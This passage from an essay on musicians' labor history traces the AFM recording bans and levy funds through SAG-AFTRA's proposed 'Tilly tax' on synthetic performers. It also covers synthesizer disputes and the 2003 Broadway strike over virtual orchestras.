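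Franklin Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply on October 4, 1944. Petrillo had once said that he would end the ban if the president requested it, but he now refused because ending it would give the last holdouts better terms than the companies that had already signed. Roosevelt could have seized the industry, but he declined on the ground that the ban was not harming the war effort enough.

### How the companies' common front broke

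Three companies, RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca, sold about 90% of the country's records before the ban. As long as all three held out, none of them lost customers to the others. Whether a company should hold out for another month can be put as a rough inequality:

pF > L

L is the profit the company loses that month because it lacks new recordings. F is what it would save in the long run by never agreeing to the fee, and p is the chance that an order or a law will free it from the fee if it waits another month. The company should wait while pF is larger than L.

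For Decca, L was high and F was low. Records were its whole business, its back catalog was thin, and its stockpile was nearly gone by September 1943. A writer interviewed by 99% Invisible says the company was close to bankruptcy. The fee was only a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record. Decca, which made about a quarter of the country's records, signed in September, and 22 small companies signed the same terms within weeks.

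RCA Victor and Columbia, by contrast, had parent companies in network radio. RCA owned NBC, and CBS owned Columbia. Network radio was thriving, so the parent companies could absorb losses on records. They also had more to lose by giving in, because a union that won payments from their record companies might demand the same from their networks. And they expected Washington to force the musicians back to work, which kept p high. DownBeat adds that anger and pride played a part, and the inequality leaves those out.

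Decca's settlement raised L for both RCA Victor and Columbia. The shellac shortage limited Decca's gains at first, but in 1944 the government eased its controls and record output began to rise. Decca had almost all the new songs to itself, and its album sales became enormous. Dozens of new labels also appeared. RCA Victor and Columbia were protected for a while by their exclusive contracts with most of the famous bandleaders. Petrillo thought these contracts were the main reason the dispute lasted so long. He told Stone (1944), in *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits*, that it would not have gone on for 28 months without them.

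In October 1944 the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his long exclusive association with RCA Victor and signed with Decca so that he could record. The bandleader Tommy Dorsey was reportedly talking to Decca too. Artists who left would still be gone after the dispute ended, so RCA Victor now stood to lose more than a few months' sales by holding out. That same month Roosevelt made clear he would not seize the industry, and the chance of government intervention dropped sharply.

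RCA Victor and Columbia signed on November 11, and RCA Victor was recording again the next afternoon. Their explanations fit the two sides of the inequality fairly well. RCA's manager said the alternative was "to abandon our record business", while Columbia's president blamed the government for failing to enforce its own orders.

The union had understood that it mattered which company settled first. In March 1943 it had turned down an offer from a small label, Musicraft, to accept Petrillo's terms, saying unofficially that it did not want to dilute the ban. Musicraft was probably too small to put pressure on the other companies, whereas Decca could take their customers and artists.

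### What the musicians won

Mars, a lawyer writing in the magazine of the union's New York local, calls the result an overwhelming success. DownBeat says the fight was for nothing. Tim Anderson, a media scholar interviewed by 99% Invisible, says Petrillo won temporarily.

The union won a payment that the three largest record companies had refused, and did so in wartime, despite a hostile public and a president's request. But Petrillo had said all along that his real target was radio. He did not expect the record companies to provide many more jobs, and he wanted stations that could afford live musicians to hire them. The settlement got him nothing from the stations. It did not limit what they could play, and it cost them nothing because the price of records did not rise. In 1949, only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round.

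The union had struck the wrong employer if it wanted to keep records off the air. The record companies could give the union money, but they had no legal power over a disc once they had sold it. Radio stations bought only about 1% of records, while 80% went to homes and 19% to jukeboxes.

The harm records were doing to musicians is also uncertain. The War Labor Board's panel thought radio and records had probably not reduced employment at all, but it was looking at a wartime boom and counting part-timers who had other jobs. The union overstated unemployment when it claimed that more than half its members were out of work, because it counted anyone who did not work full time in music as unemployed.

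Mars also argues that the ban changed popular taste because big bands could not make records and singers such as Sinatra and Crosby took their place. This is plausible up to a point. In 1943 a singer could record with a choir while a bandleader could not record at all, and Columbia's reissue credited Sinatra with a record originally credited to James's band. But the choral recordings soon stopped, and Sinatra and Perry Como, like Duke Ellington and Benny Goodman, then could not record until November 1944. Crosby was also already a star of radio, records and film, and Sinatra had left Dorsey's band to sing on his own by the fall of 1942, before the stockpiles ran out.

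The draft also took the bands' players, and gasoline rationing made touring difficult. A 20% federal tax on prices at places with live music encouraged owners to install jukeboxes instead. The ban probably sped up a change that had already begun, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of these other problems.

Jazz historians have a similar complaint about bebop, which Charlie Parker, Dizzy Gillespie and others were developing in Harlem clubs during the ban. Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today* cites the historian Scott DeVeaux, who doubts that companies short of shellac would have recorded it even without the ban. After Decca signed with the union, small labels also signed and began recording bebop, starting with Apollo in February 1944. They took a chance on little-known players partly because RCA Victor and Columbia had most of the stars under contract.

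### The second ban

All the contracts ended on December 31, 1947. By then the Taft-Hartley Act had made it illegal for the union to run the fund alone, and Petrillo would not agree to change that arrangement. He had already dared Congress to "make a law to make us go to work", and in October he announced that members would never again record for any company.

This time the companies had stockpiled recordings. *Time* reported late in 1947 that they were boasting of a backlog that would last a year or more. Leiter thinks they had enough for several years, apart from new hits, and that the big companies would have lost money if the ban had ended at once. The musicians had built this stockpile. The Blue Moment's *The Day the Music Stopped* (2013) describes sessions around the clock, apparently with the players' willing cooperation. A three-hour session paid at least $41.25, and one player who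 turned it down would have made no difference to the backlog. The union could have limited sessions in the final months but evidently did not.

New songs were again the weak point. According to Time, publishers held back their best tunes for months so that harmonica groups would not record them. Imports grew throughout the year, even though musicians' unions in Britain, Mexico, Cuba, Chile and South Africa supported the ban.

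In 1948 no company settled before the others, as Decca had in 1943. The 1944 contracts with RCA Victor and Columbia allowed their artists to record elsewhere if the union struck either company, which would have made it much harder for that company to hold out while a rival was recording. But every company's contract ended on the same day, and Petrillo would not discuss a general settlement with any of them until September, so the artists had no other company to record for.

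The ban ended on December 14, after eleven and a half months. The companies kept paying fees, now to an independent trustee, and session pay stayed at its 1946 level. The union gave up its claim to fees on records sold since January in exchange for higher future rates. Time magazine wrote that both sides had been willing to settle all along and had only needed a legal way to do it. If so, the 1948 ban shows how well a stockpile of recordings can protect employers, but it is a poor test of how much a refusal to record could win.

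### When a model has already been trained

Petrillo's method depended on old recordings losing their value quickly. In 1942 that took less than a year, because customers wanted new songs and the stockpile could not supply them. A music model trained on existing recordings can perform a song written this morning. Its owner may eventually want new recordings, since styles change and new performers appear, but that need is much less urgent than a record company's need for new songs to sell.

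The union also had to keep substitutes scarce. In 1943 listeners could easily tell a choir from the band it was imitating. Generated music is a closer substitute, close enough for Universal and Warner to license recordings to the services that make it. Foreign and nonunion recordings are also harder to shut out now because outsiders often cannot tell which recordings were used to train a model, whereas the musicians at WNEW could hear what Martin Block was playing.

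Competition among employers is the condition most likely to hold. Record labels and AI companies compete for artists and customers, and one of them might settle before the others, as Decca did. But Decca gained because its two big rivals could not make new records with a band. A company that settled with musicians today would gain much less if its rivals' models kept producing new music without musicians.

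A refusal to record should therefore work best where a company needs a particular person to perform, as for a star's next album or a session recorded to train a model. It should also work better before a company has collected its training data than afterward. Session players whom listeners cannot name are in a weaker position than they were in 1942, and they have only contract and copyright claims over recordings already used to train a model.

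## Levies on recordings and the dispute over who received them

The record companies paid the fee that Petrillo won in 1943 and 1944 into a levy fund, and the musicians who made the records received no share for having played on them. Employers pay into a levy fund according to how much they use or sell a technology, and whoever controls the fund spends the money on workers as a group. Employers can still use the technology, but they have to share some of the proceeds. The parties have to agree on who pays, what the levy is calculated on, who controls the money and who gets it. Congress objected to the AFM's control of its fund, and the union's own recording musicians objected to the choice of recipients.

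### The 1944 fee

The contracts eventually bound about 600 companies to pay a fee on every record they made with the union's members. The percentages are calculated from the fee schedule in Leiter.

| Retail price of the record | Fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | ¼ cent | 0.7% |
| $2 | 5 cents | 2.5% |
| More than $2 | 2.5% of the price | 2.5% |

A two-dollar record cost less than six times as much as a 35-cent one but carried twenty times the fee. In a later lawsuit, *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, Judge Gignoux (1959) put the overall rate at about 1% of retail prices. But the fund's successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), writes in its history that Decca agreed to pay 2.5% of its gross sales. In Leiter's schedule, the fee reaches 2.5% of the price only for expensive records. Part of the difference may be that record companies received less than the retail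 price of the records they sold.

For radio, the companies paid 3% of what they earned from library transcriptions, discs that stations could play repeatedly. They paid nothing on a commercial transcription made for a single broadcast.

The union alone controlled its pool, the Recording and Transcription Fund. It divided the money among about 700 locals according to their membership, and the locals hired musicians to play free concerts. The fund collected about $4.5 million and spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1949. Mars reports that 45,000 musicians received wages from it, which works out to about $100 each.

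A levy of a quarter of a cent was too small to discourage anyone from making a record, and the companies could not avoid paying it by hiring nonmembers.

### How the 1948 trust complied with the law

Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for an employer to give money to its employees' representative, and for the representative to accept it. It exempted welfare funds that employers and employees ran with equal representation. But those funds had to benefit the contributing employers' own workers, and most of the people the AFM wanted to pay had never worked for a record company. The companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and the union's second refusal to record began the next day.

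The AFM drafted a plan under which an independent trustee would receive the money and hire the musicians. The companies would consider it only if their lawyers, the Justice Department and a leading Republican all approved. Senator Robert Taft, the main author of the act, approved the plan on the day he received it. The attorney general and the Labor Department's chief lawyer also agreed, and the parties signed on December 14, 1948.

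The companies chose the trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had run a radio station and had bargained against the AFM for the broadcasters in 1937. When Petrillo heard the name by telephone, he said that anyone the companies approved of was all right with him. The Secretary of Labor would appoint any successor. The trust agreements barred the trustee from representing the union and required him to spend the money, in the public interest, on free public concerts. He had to pay union scale but could hire nonmembers. According to Time's *Pass That Peace Pipe*, the new fee was 1% of the retail price on records under a dollar and slightly higher than before on more expensive ones. The fee on a 35-cent record rose by 40%.

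The union gave up control of the money but could still enforce payment by the companies. It could audit their books and suspend its labor agreement with any company that failed to pay the trust.

Shareholders of RCA, CBS, Decca and Loew's, which owned MGM Records, sued to stop the payments. The parties agreed that the trust did not fit any of the exceptions in section 302, so the case depended on whether Rosenbaum was a "representative of employees". The Supreme Court had held in 1956 that the term meant someone employees authorized to act for them in dealings with their employers. On paper, Rosenbaum did not meet that definition, since the employers had picked him and the agreements disqualified anyone who represented labor.

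The shareholders had a better argument about how the trust worked in practice. Rosenbaum had to spend money in 654 areas, and the first allocation gave 444 of them less than $1,000 each. He asked the Red Cross, the Rotary Clubs and others to propose concerts, but none would take on the work. He then turned to the AFM's locals. Petrillo and his board at first refused to take part because they feared breaking the law. Once they relented, every proposal went through a local, and the man who had administered the union's old fund certified each one that Rosenbaum approved.

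Gignoux still ruled for the trust. Rosenbaum made the final decisions and had turned down some proposals, such as those for concerts that were not open to the public. He mailed a check to each player, so no money passed through the union. Congress had aimed section 302 at funds that union officials could spend as they liked without accounting to anyone, and the judge found no such fund here. Mars describes the trust as jointly administered by labor and management, but the court record shows a single independent trustee.

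In its first ten years the trust took in more than $23 million. Rosenbaum paid musicians nearly $16 million of it in over 1.35 million payments, for more than 147,000 performances. The average payment was about $12, and the average performance employed nine musicians and cost $109. Administration cost another $1.3 million. Nonmembers were eligible, but by mid-1958 they had received $288,146, less than 2% of the total.

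### The television levy

In 1951 Petrillo extended the idea to television. Under an agreement with the four networks, any producer who wanted AFM musicians to record the music for a filmed show had to pay the trust 5% of the show's entire budget, and another 5% each time it was rerun. Burlingame (1997), in *For the Record*, a history published by an association of recording musicians, gives the example of a half-hour show with a $50,000 budget. Its producer owed the trust $2,500, in addition to the musicians' wages. Twenty musicians at the union's phonograph scale of $41.25 for a three-hour session would have cost $825, so the levy could be three times the payroll.

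A producer who hired no union musicians owed nothing. The makers of *I Love Lucy* and *Dragnet* paid, but most other producers bought or built libraries of music recorded in England, Germany and Mexico. CBS's music director went abroad every year to record hundreds of hours of it. Burlingame reports that by 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used such music. Economists would call this leakage, the movement of work to producers, countries or formats that an agreement does not cover.

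The levy was probably not the only reason producers used foreign library music. They could reuse a library recording, so it would have been cheaper than a new score even without the levy. Foreign library music almost disappeared from American television within about two years of the levy's end, which suggests that the levy had mattered a good deal. But the contracts that replaced the levy also required producers to hold a minimum number of recording sessions, so the recovery in work does not show how much the levy alone had driven away.

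The design was at fault as well as the rate. The 1944 fee and the television levy both applied to recordings made with union musicians, so the union was in effect taxing the employment of its own members. Record companies could not make records without these musicians, but a television producer could get a usable score from a music library.

### The recording musicians' revolt

Recording musicians in Los Angeles lost work because of the television levy and also lost income directly to the trust. In 1954 the union negotiated a 10% raise for phonograph sessions, the first in eight years, and sent all of it to the trust. Musicians who had played on a film score used to receive $25 when the studio sold the film to television. In June 1955 Petrillo and his board told the studios to pay that money to the trust too. By one estimate, Los Angeles musicians lost $2.5 million in nine months.

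They had little hope of changing this through the union. Their branch, Local 47, was the second largest in the country, but it had only 16,500 of the AFM's 260,000 members, and the many small locals that received money from the trust could outvote the big cities at conventions. When Petrillo told the 1956 convention that he had created a new principle, "givin' money to the non-employed", the delegates roared approval.

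In February 1956 about 2,800 members of Local 47 met at the Hollywood Palladium and voted to replace their president with Cecil Read, a leading studio trumpeter. The AFM expelled Read and a dozen of his supporters. The dissidents filed four lawsuits against the union, demanding more than $15 million, and eventually settled for about $3.5 million.

The AFM struck the film studios in February 1958. A month into the strike, Read founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. Petrillo announced his retirement in May, and in July the studio musicians voted 580 to 484 to have the Guild bargain for them. The Guild's contract dropped the 5% levy and guaranteed at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a filmed series. It also let musicians vote on their own contracts, which the AFM had never done. In return, the studios got rid of their salaried orchestras, which had employed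 about 300 musicians. The AFM accused the Guild of giving up payments for reuse.

Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, adopted much of the Guild's program. He abolished the television levy, began reducing the payments to the trust, and returned the diverted raises to the players. The AFM won back representation at the studios in September 1960, by 473 votes to 408. Within two months it had a contract that guaranteed six sessions for every 13 hour-long episodes.

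Kenin and Read settled their dispute a year later. In a letter dated September 5, 1961, Kenin promised to renegotiate the record contracts so that half of the money due to the trust would go to the musicians who had made the records. He also promised to seek residuals in other kinds of recording, to let musicians ratify the contracts they worked under, and to set up a committee of recording musicians to advise the union's negotiators. The AFM took the expelled members back without penalty, and the Guild dissolved.

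### Who had the better claim to the money

The first argument for Petrillo's fund is that players whom records put out of work have no contract with the record company and no copyright in the record, so a levy fund may be their only way to get anything. Mars credits Petrillo with the new idea that employers should share responsibility for the unemployment their technology causes. The union's booklet *Eventful Decade* said that the fund "helped all". The Music Performance Trust Fund calls itself the ancestor of all the AFM's pension and residual funds, including those that now pay recording musicians directly.

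The recording musicians replied that the union was giving away their earnings. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (Berliner, 2016), a session player's answer to Mars, points out that these musicians were on strike for a third of the 1940s and that all the royalties went to the fund. Berliner and Burlingame both say that most of the recipients made their living outside music, and they cite a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article that reported the trust had distributed $2,080,000 among 179,000 people, an average of $11.60 each.

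That average is almost the same as the $12 per payment in the court record, so the magazine probably counted each payment as a separate musician. A musician who played several concerts in a year would have received several payments. Even so, a few checks of that size could not replace a lost job, while the same $2,080,000 would have given 2,000 recording musicians more than $1,000 each.

The worst accusations are harder to believe. The saxophonist Justin Gordon, one of the dissidents, called the trust a "political slush fund" and said that many locals handed out the money without holding concerts. But the court record describes a signed payroll for every performance. Gordon's description may fit the earlier fund better, since Mars says that unemployed members also received money from it. Burlingame and Berliner report that Petrillo diverted $275,000 from the trust to a pension fund for top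 officials, but Gignoux found that none of the trust's money went to the union or its officers.

Petrillo could benefit politically without breaking any rules, because the ordinary distribution favored the small locals that kept him in office. That distribution also compensated people poorly for the work they had lost to records. The trust divided its money by area, regardless of who had lost work, so a violinist dismissed by a radio station had no better claim than a dentist who played on weekends. The 1961 settlement gave half of the money to recording musicians but did not target the other half any more precisely at those who had lost work.

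### The fund today

The Music Performance Trust Fund still pays for free concerts in parks, schools and retirement homes, but it is smaller than it was, even after a recent recovery. It supported just over 2,000 events in the year to April 2019, according to *Our Mission*. Its grants then rose from $2.5 million to more than $3.7 million in the year to April 2023 (Music Performance Trust Fund news page, 2026), and to about $4.7 million the year after. The *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025) attributes part of the growth in concerts to a decision to pay the full cost of some cultural and historic events instead of sharing it with local sponsors.

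The Music Performance Trust Fund gave $4.57 million toward 4,728 performances in the year to April 2025, a little under $1,000 each, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). In the 1950s it supported about three times as many performances a year. Consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold since 1955, so that year's $2,080,000 would be worth about $25 million now, more than five times the current grants. The 1961 split accounts for part of the decline.

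The fund has outlasted the products whose sales first financed it because the parties kept changing which revenue the payments are based on. That revenue now includes streaming and some licensing income as well as physical sales. But three companies pay about 97% of what the fund receives from the industry, so it depends heavily on the AFM's contracts with a few record labels.

### The "Tilly tax"

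SAG-AFTRA has tried to revive the levy for synthetic performers, AI-generated figures that look human but are not recognizable as any real person. The proposed levy is called the "Tilly tax" after the best-known synthetic performer, the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood. It would require a production using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a human to play the part. Swezey (2026) reported in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* that the aim was to make synthetic performers cost as much as real ones. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the economic incentives had to "drive work for humans".

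The actors would thus avoid Petrillo's mistake in television, where producers owed a levy for hiring union members. The actors' levy would instead fall on employers that leave union members out.

The film and television studios refused the tax in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that two studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and the studios have long resisted contract terms on technology they have not yet used. They agreed instead to justify and bargain over each use. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because a levy on something they never did would have cost them nothing. They presumably wanted to keep synthetic performers cheap to use later. They also worried, reasonably, about fixing a price for four years before anyone knew what synthetic performers would be good for. In July 2026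 The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reported that the character would star in a movie, so the studios may not be able to call such use hypothetical for long.

Advertisers had already accepted a version of the tax. Their contract with SAG-AFTRA (2025), which runs from April 2025 to March 2028, bars producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". Those who do must pay the union's health and retirement plans everything a human would have earned in the role.

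A producer who has a legitimate reason must also pay if the commercial has at least one human principal performer on camera. Within 30 days of the first broadcast, the producer owes the plans 1.5 session fees plus the usual benefit contributions. A session fee is the minimum for a day's work on a commercial. The contract then adds the minimum fees for showing the commercial, but its wording could mean either that the producer owes those fees in full or that the producer owes only the benefit contributions on them. For a year on streaming services, an actor's minimum is $10,000, so the producer would owe that amount on the first reading and about $2,000 to $2,350 on the second, depending on the contribution rate. The full amount fits the idea of a Tilly tax better, but an arbitrator might have to decide.

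For a commercial with only synthetic performers, the contract sets no price. The producer and the union must negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any". SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary for members omits those two words. An advertiser who replaces one of two actors therefore owes a fixed minimum, while one who replaces both might pay nothing, provided that saving money was not a material reason. The definition of a synthetic performer also excludes any figure with a human voice, so an advertiser could hire a voice actor, generate the face and body, and owe nothing under this clause.

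The contract also avoids the problem that ended Petrillo's first fund, because it sends the money to benefit plans that employers and the union run jointly, as section 302 allows. The union has some ways to catch producers who do not pay. The plans must tell the union about each payment they receive, and a California law that the union supported will require advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

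### Deterring use and compensating losers

A levy can discourage employers from using a machine, or it can raise money for the people the machine displaces. It can do some of both, but the two aims conflict, because employers pay only when they go ahead. If a synthetic performer would save an advertiser S dollars on a role and the levy is t, the advertiser uses it only when S is greater than t. Suppose there are 100 roles, with savings spread evenly between zero and $10,000. The fund then receives

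t × 100 × (1 − t/10,000)

The numbers are invented, but they show the conflict.

| Levy per role | Roles given to synthetic performers | Paid into the fund |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 90 | $90,000 |
| $5,000 | 50 | $250,000 |
| $9,000 | 10 | $90,000 |
| $10,000 | 0 | $0 |

The fund collects the most money when actors lose half the roles. Levies of $1,000 and $9,000 raise the same amount, but actors lose 90 roles under the first and 10 under the second, so a union cannot judge a levy by its revenue. If the software improves and the savings grow, a fixed levy will raise more money and protect fewer jobs.

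The record fee was at the low end of this scale. It raised money for decades without deterring anyone. The commercials contract is much nearer the high end, at least if producers owe the full fees, because it removes most of what they would save on an actor's pay. They would still save on travel, wardrobe and shooting days, and those savings might be enough to justify using a synthetic performer even at the full price.

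As compensation, the clause has the same weakness as Petrillo's funds. Nobody can say which actor would have had the role, so the money goes to plans that serve members in general. Actors usually qualify for health coverage by earning enough under union contracts, and the clause does not count the fees for a synthetic performer toward anyone's earnings. An actor who lost enough work to synthetic performers could therefore lose coverage under a health plan partly funded by those fees.

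## Synthesizers, virtual orchestras and minimum staffing

Unlike a record, a synthesizer needs a player, who may well belong to the union. When one keyboard player covers the parts of ten string and brass players, ten members lose work and an eleventh gains some. A ban would protect the ten but take work from the eleventh, who pays the same dues. Musicians' unions in the United States and Britain tried to restrict synthesizers, with little success. They did better with minimum staffing, which sets how many people an employer must hire without restricting its choice of equipment.

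### The Moog and the American union

Robert Moog, an engineer in upstate New York, built his first synthesizer in 1964. It made sounds electronically, which players shaped by turning knobs and plugging cables between modules. A complete system cost about $10,000 in 1967, according to *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer* (Pinch and Trocco 1998). Most buyers were universities and a few rich musicians until 1969, when Wendy Carlos had a huge hit with *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on a Moog. That year Moog's New York salesman, Walter Sear, sold 40 systems to companies that made commercial music, and his West Coast counterpart sold more.

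When Moog took a synthesizer on the "Today" show, the electricians' union and the musicians' union, the AFM, argued over whose members should switch it on and operate it. The AFM then worried about jobs and negotiated a restriction that kept the Moog out of union work for a time. Moog thought the union had misunderstood his invention and imagined that it had a button marked "Jascha Heifetz". Sear, himself a musician who earned his living playing the tuba in Broadway shows, eventually persuaded the union that the synthesizer took skill to play. The AFM accepted synthesizer players as a category of musician, though other members treated them with suspicion for years.

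The early Moog was no threat to a theater orchestra. It could play only one note at a time, and changing its sound took so long that one synthesizer band, Mother Mallard, showed cartoons between pieces. Studio musicians who recorded advertising jingles and film cues had more reason to worry, because one player could use a Moog to record part after part on tape. But few of Carlos's imitators sold many records, and the market for the big systems collapsed in 1970. The AFM's restriction was never tested against a cheap synthesizer that could imitate an orchestra convincingly.

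### What the British union decided in 1982

The British Musicians' Union had been nervous about electronic instruments since the 1960s. *Beatbox*, a doctoral thesis on drum machines (Smith, 2024), recounts that the union warned against "robot drummers" in 1967. It meant devices like the Wurlitzer SideMan, a large cabinet that produced ten percussion sounds. Unions in both countries argued that such machines were "dehumanising", according to the summary of a chapter by Angliss in *Material Culture and Electronic Sound*.

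By 1980 synthesizers could play chords and make a passable string sound. Geoff Downes, the Buggles' keyboard player, recalled that when the band re-recorded "Video Killed the Radio Star" for the BBC's *Top of the Pops*, a union official threatened to take action if he thought Downes was getting string sounds out of a synthesizer. Musicians generally had to join the union to appear on the program, which gave the union leverage over them.

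Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with synthesizer players in place of the orchestra he had used on his previous tour. On May 23 the union's Central London Branch passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any other electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". The branch particularly feared that West End theaters would fill their orchestra pits with technicians.

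Popular accounts disagree about what happened next. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* reports that the union's executive committee resolved to ban synthesizers later that year and that the ban, which hardly anyone enforced, lasted until 1997. Yet it also cites MUHistory, a website on the union's history, for the statement that the ban was never union policy. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, writes that the motion never became official policy and that the executive's resolution, in November, was much more nuanced. But Duxson also writes that the union lifted "their ban" in the late 1990s, which makes little sense if there was no national ban.

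The best source is John Morton, the union's general secretary from 1971. He told One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985) that the complaints about tours like Manilow's were the reaction of people who had lost work and did not amount to "a policy on synthesisers". One branch voted for a ban, but the national union did not adopt it. The 1997 date may come from another decision, since MusicRadar reports that the union began to admit DJs that year.

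The motion still divided the membership. Synthesizer players, many of them union members, briefly set up a rival body, the Union of Sound Synthesists, and the music press mocked the "MU loonies". By 1985 Morton was pointing out that the union's session musicians included people who played synthesizers and people who operated the Linndrum, a popular drum machine. He seemed to expect drummers to become drum machine programmers, and he said the union had a duty to look after the people affected in the meantime.

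Morton cared more about the number of people on a job. If an engagement was "worth 10 people", he said, ten people should work on it, whatever they played. He had never heard anyone object to a musician who used a Fairlight, an early digital sampler, to produce a string quartet. But he expected trouble if an arranger used two string players and a synthesizer to avoid paying a full string section. That test depended on the arranger's motives, which are hard to prove, and the union had apparently not written it down.

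The union could be flexible about the number of musicians too. It objected when the skater Robin Cousins planned a touring ice show with taped music copied from commercial records. Morton said the union would probably have settled for a newly recorded tape and some work for a live band at the interval. Jayne Torvill and Christopher Dean had already agreed to make a new tape for a similar show. Cousins refused to change his plans, and the show did not go ahead.

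### Session work

Reliable counts of the session work musicians lost to electronic instruments are hard to find. One Two Testing reported that the British union's membership had held steady at around 38,000 for several years, but the union admitted anyone who earned money from music, so a violinist who had lost half her sessions would still have counted as a member. Smith concludes that drum machines did not make drummers obsolete, though a producer no longer had to hire an expensive session drummer and a band could manage without one.

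Electronic instruments also created work, usually for fewer people. Dave Borden of Mother Mallard spent about a morning making three minutes of sounds for *The Exorcist* and received a few thousand dollars. In the 1980s a few specialists made a living programming sounds on the Yamaha DX7 for other musicians. Orchestras now earn fees by recording sample libraries, which composers use instead of hiring an orchestra, so the players are helping to replace their colleagues, as recording musicians did in Petrillo's day.

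### Orchestra minimums on Broadway

The AFM's New York branch, Local 802, had a stronger defense in the theaters. Its contract with the Broadway producers set a minimum number of musicians for each theater, based mainly on the size of the house. In early 2003 the minimum at the largest theaters was 24 to 26. A producer could put as many synthesizers in the pit as the composer liked, but still had to hire that many musicians.

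A minimum staffing rule removes most of the reason to replace players with a machine. If the contract requires 24 musicians, a producer with an orchestra of 24 saves nothing by using a synthesizer that can imitate eight of them. The rule also avoids setting union members against each other, because the keyboard player counts toward the minimum and the union does not have to decide which instruments are legitimate. But the protection lasts only until the contract expires, when the union and the producers negotiate over the savings from a smaller orchestra.

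But a theater's size is a poor guide to how many musicians a show needs. A rock musical written for ten players might open in a theater with a minimum of 24. Producers used to meet the requirement by hiring "walkers", musicians who were paid without playing, as some theater orchestras had been after sound film arrived. In 1993 the two sides agreed on a procedure that let a producer ask for a smaller orchestra on artistic grounds.

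### The strike of March 2003

When the contract came up for renewal in 2003, the League of American Theatres and Producers proposed cutting the largest minimums to as few as seven players and using virtual orchestras in place of the other players. A virtual orchestra is a computer system that plays recorded samples of real instruments while an operator keeps it in time with the conductor and singers. The composer Frederick Bianchi and David B. Smith had been developing the idea since 1988, and the Kentucky Opera used their system for *Hansel and Gretel* in 1995. The Broadway producers said they would replace the whole orchestra with such systems if the musicians went on strike.

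In the weeks before the deadline, the union ran a campaign called "Save Live Broadway", which collected more than 30,000 signatures. When 325 musicians walked out on Friday, March 7, about 650 actors and 350 stagehands joined them, and every Broadway musical closed except *Cabaret*, which had a different contract.

In 2003, Broadway producers had a virtual orchestra ready to replace 325 musicians, but they had no substitute for the thousand other people who sang, danced and moved the scenery. The producers expected the machine to improve their outside option, but the other unions kept it close to zero by refusing to work. The actors also had their own interest in the dispute, since they would have had to perform to a computer's accompaniment every night. Theater musicians in the late 1920s had no such help from the projectionists.

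The closed theaters were also costing restaurants, hotels and taxi drivers a lot of money. On Monday night Mayor Michael Bloomberg brought the two sides to his official residence with a mediator, and they settled early the next morning. They lowered the minimum at the largest theaters to 18 or 19 musicians and fixed it there for ten years.

The producers thus got roughly a third of the cut they had proposed for the biggest theaters, where the musicians lost about a quarter of their guaranteed places. In return, the minimum could not fall any further for a decade, much longer than under an ordinary contract, however much the software improved. The public campaign, which included a petition and a mock funeral for live music in Times Square, resembled the AFM's Music Defense League of 1930, but the actors and stagehands probably made more difference than the petition.

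### The Sinfonia and the years since

Virtual orchestras had more success where musicians lacked these minimums. The best-known model was the Sinfonia, made by Realtime Music Solutions. Local 802 got the small Opera Company of Brooklyn to promise not to use it. In 2004 the manufacturer complained about that promise to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law. The same year the union picketed an off-Broadway musical, *The Joys of Sex*, for using a Sinfonia. In London, the long-running production of *Les Misérables* moved to a smaller theater in 2004 and used a Sinfonia to make up for a smaller orchestra, despite the British union's objections.

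The legal complaint also suggests that minimum staffing is easier to defend legally, because a clause that requires 18 musicians does not mention anyone's product. American law generally forbids a union and an employer to agree to boycott another company's product. In 1967 the Supreme Court allowed agreements that preserve work the employees already do, but a union may have to argue about whether a particular promise qualifies.

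The ten-year guarantee ended in 2013, and the minimums are still in the Broadway contract, though they have had some gaps. In 2010 the producers of a *West Side Story* revival replaced five string players with a synthesizer partway through the run. The contract did not protect those jobs, apparently because the orchestra was well above the minimum. The next year the disco musical *Priscilla Queen of the Desert* opened with about half the number of musicians its theater normally required. Its producers argued that disco was supposed to sound recorded, so recorded strings were an artistic choice. The union protested, but the case showed how broadly a producer could try to interpret an exemption based on style. In October 2025 the Broadway musicians came close to another strike over pay, health coverage and job security before they settled.

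### Paying for players the producer does not want

Economists and employers call it featherbedding when a union makes an employer pay for workers the employer does not need. The standard example is the railroad fireman, who tended the fire on steam locomotives and, under union rules, kept his job on diesel locomotives that had no fire. The objection is that society loses whatever these workers could have produced elsewhere. Higher costs may also keep some shows from opening and hiring anyone.

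How much labor a minimum staffing rule wastes depends on three amounts: a musician's weekly pay (w), what the musician adds to the show's weekly ticket sales (v), and what the musician could earn in another job (a). Without the rule, a producer would not hire a musician who adds less than their pay (v < w). But the rule wastes labor only if the musician also adds less than they could earn elsewhere (v < a).

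Suppose w is $2,000 and v is $750 (both invented). The producer loses $1,250 a week on each musician the rule adds. If the musician could have earned $1,000 elsewhere, the musician gains $1,000, and the two together are $250 worse off. If the musician could have earned only $500, the gain is $1,500, and the two together are $250 better off. In the second case, the producer would have hired the musician at $700 a week without a staffing rule if union scale had allowed it. A staffing minimum can therefore undo some of the job losses that a high wage causes. It can also require musicians who could earn more elsewhere than they are worth to the producer, and basing the minimum on the size of the theater doesn't prevent that.

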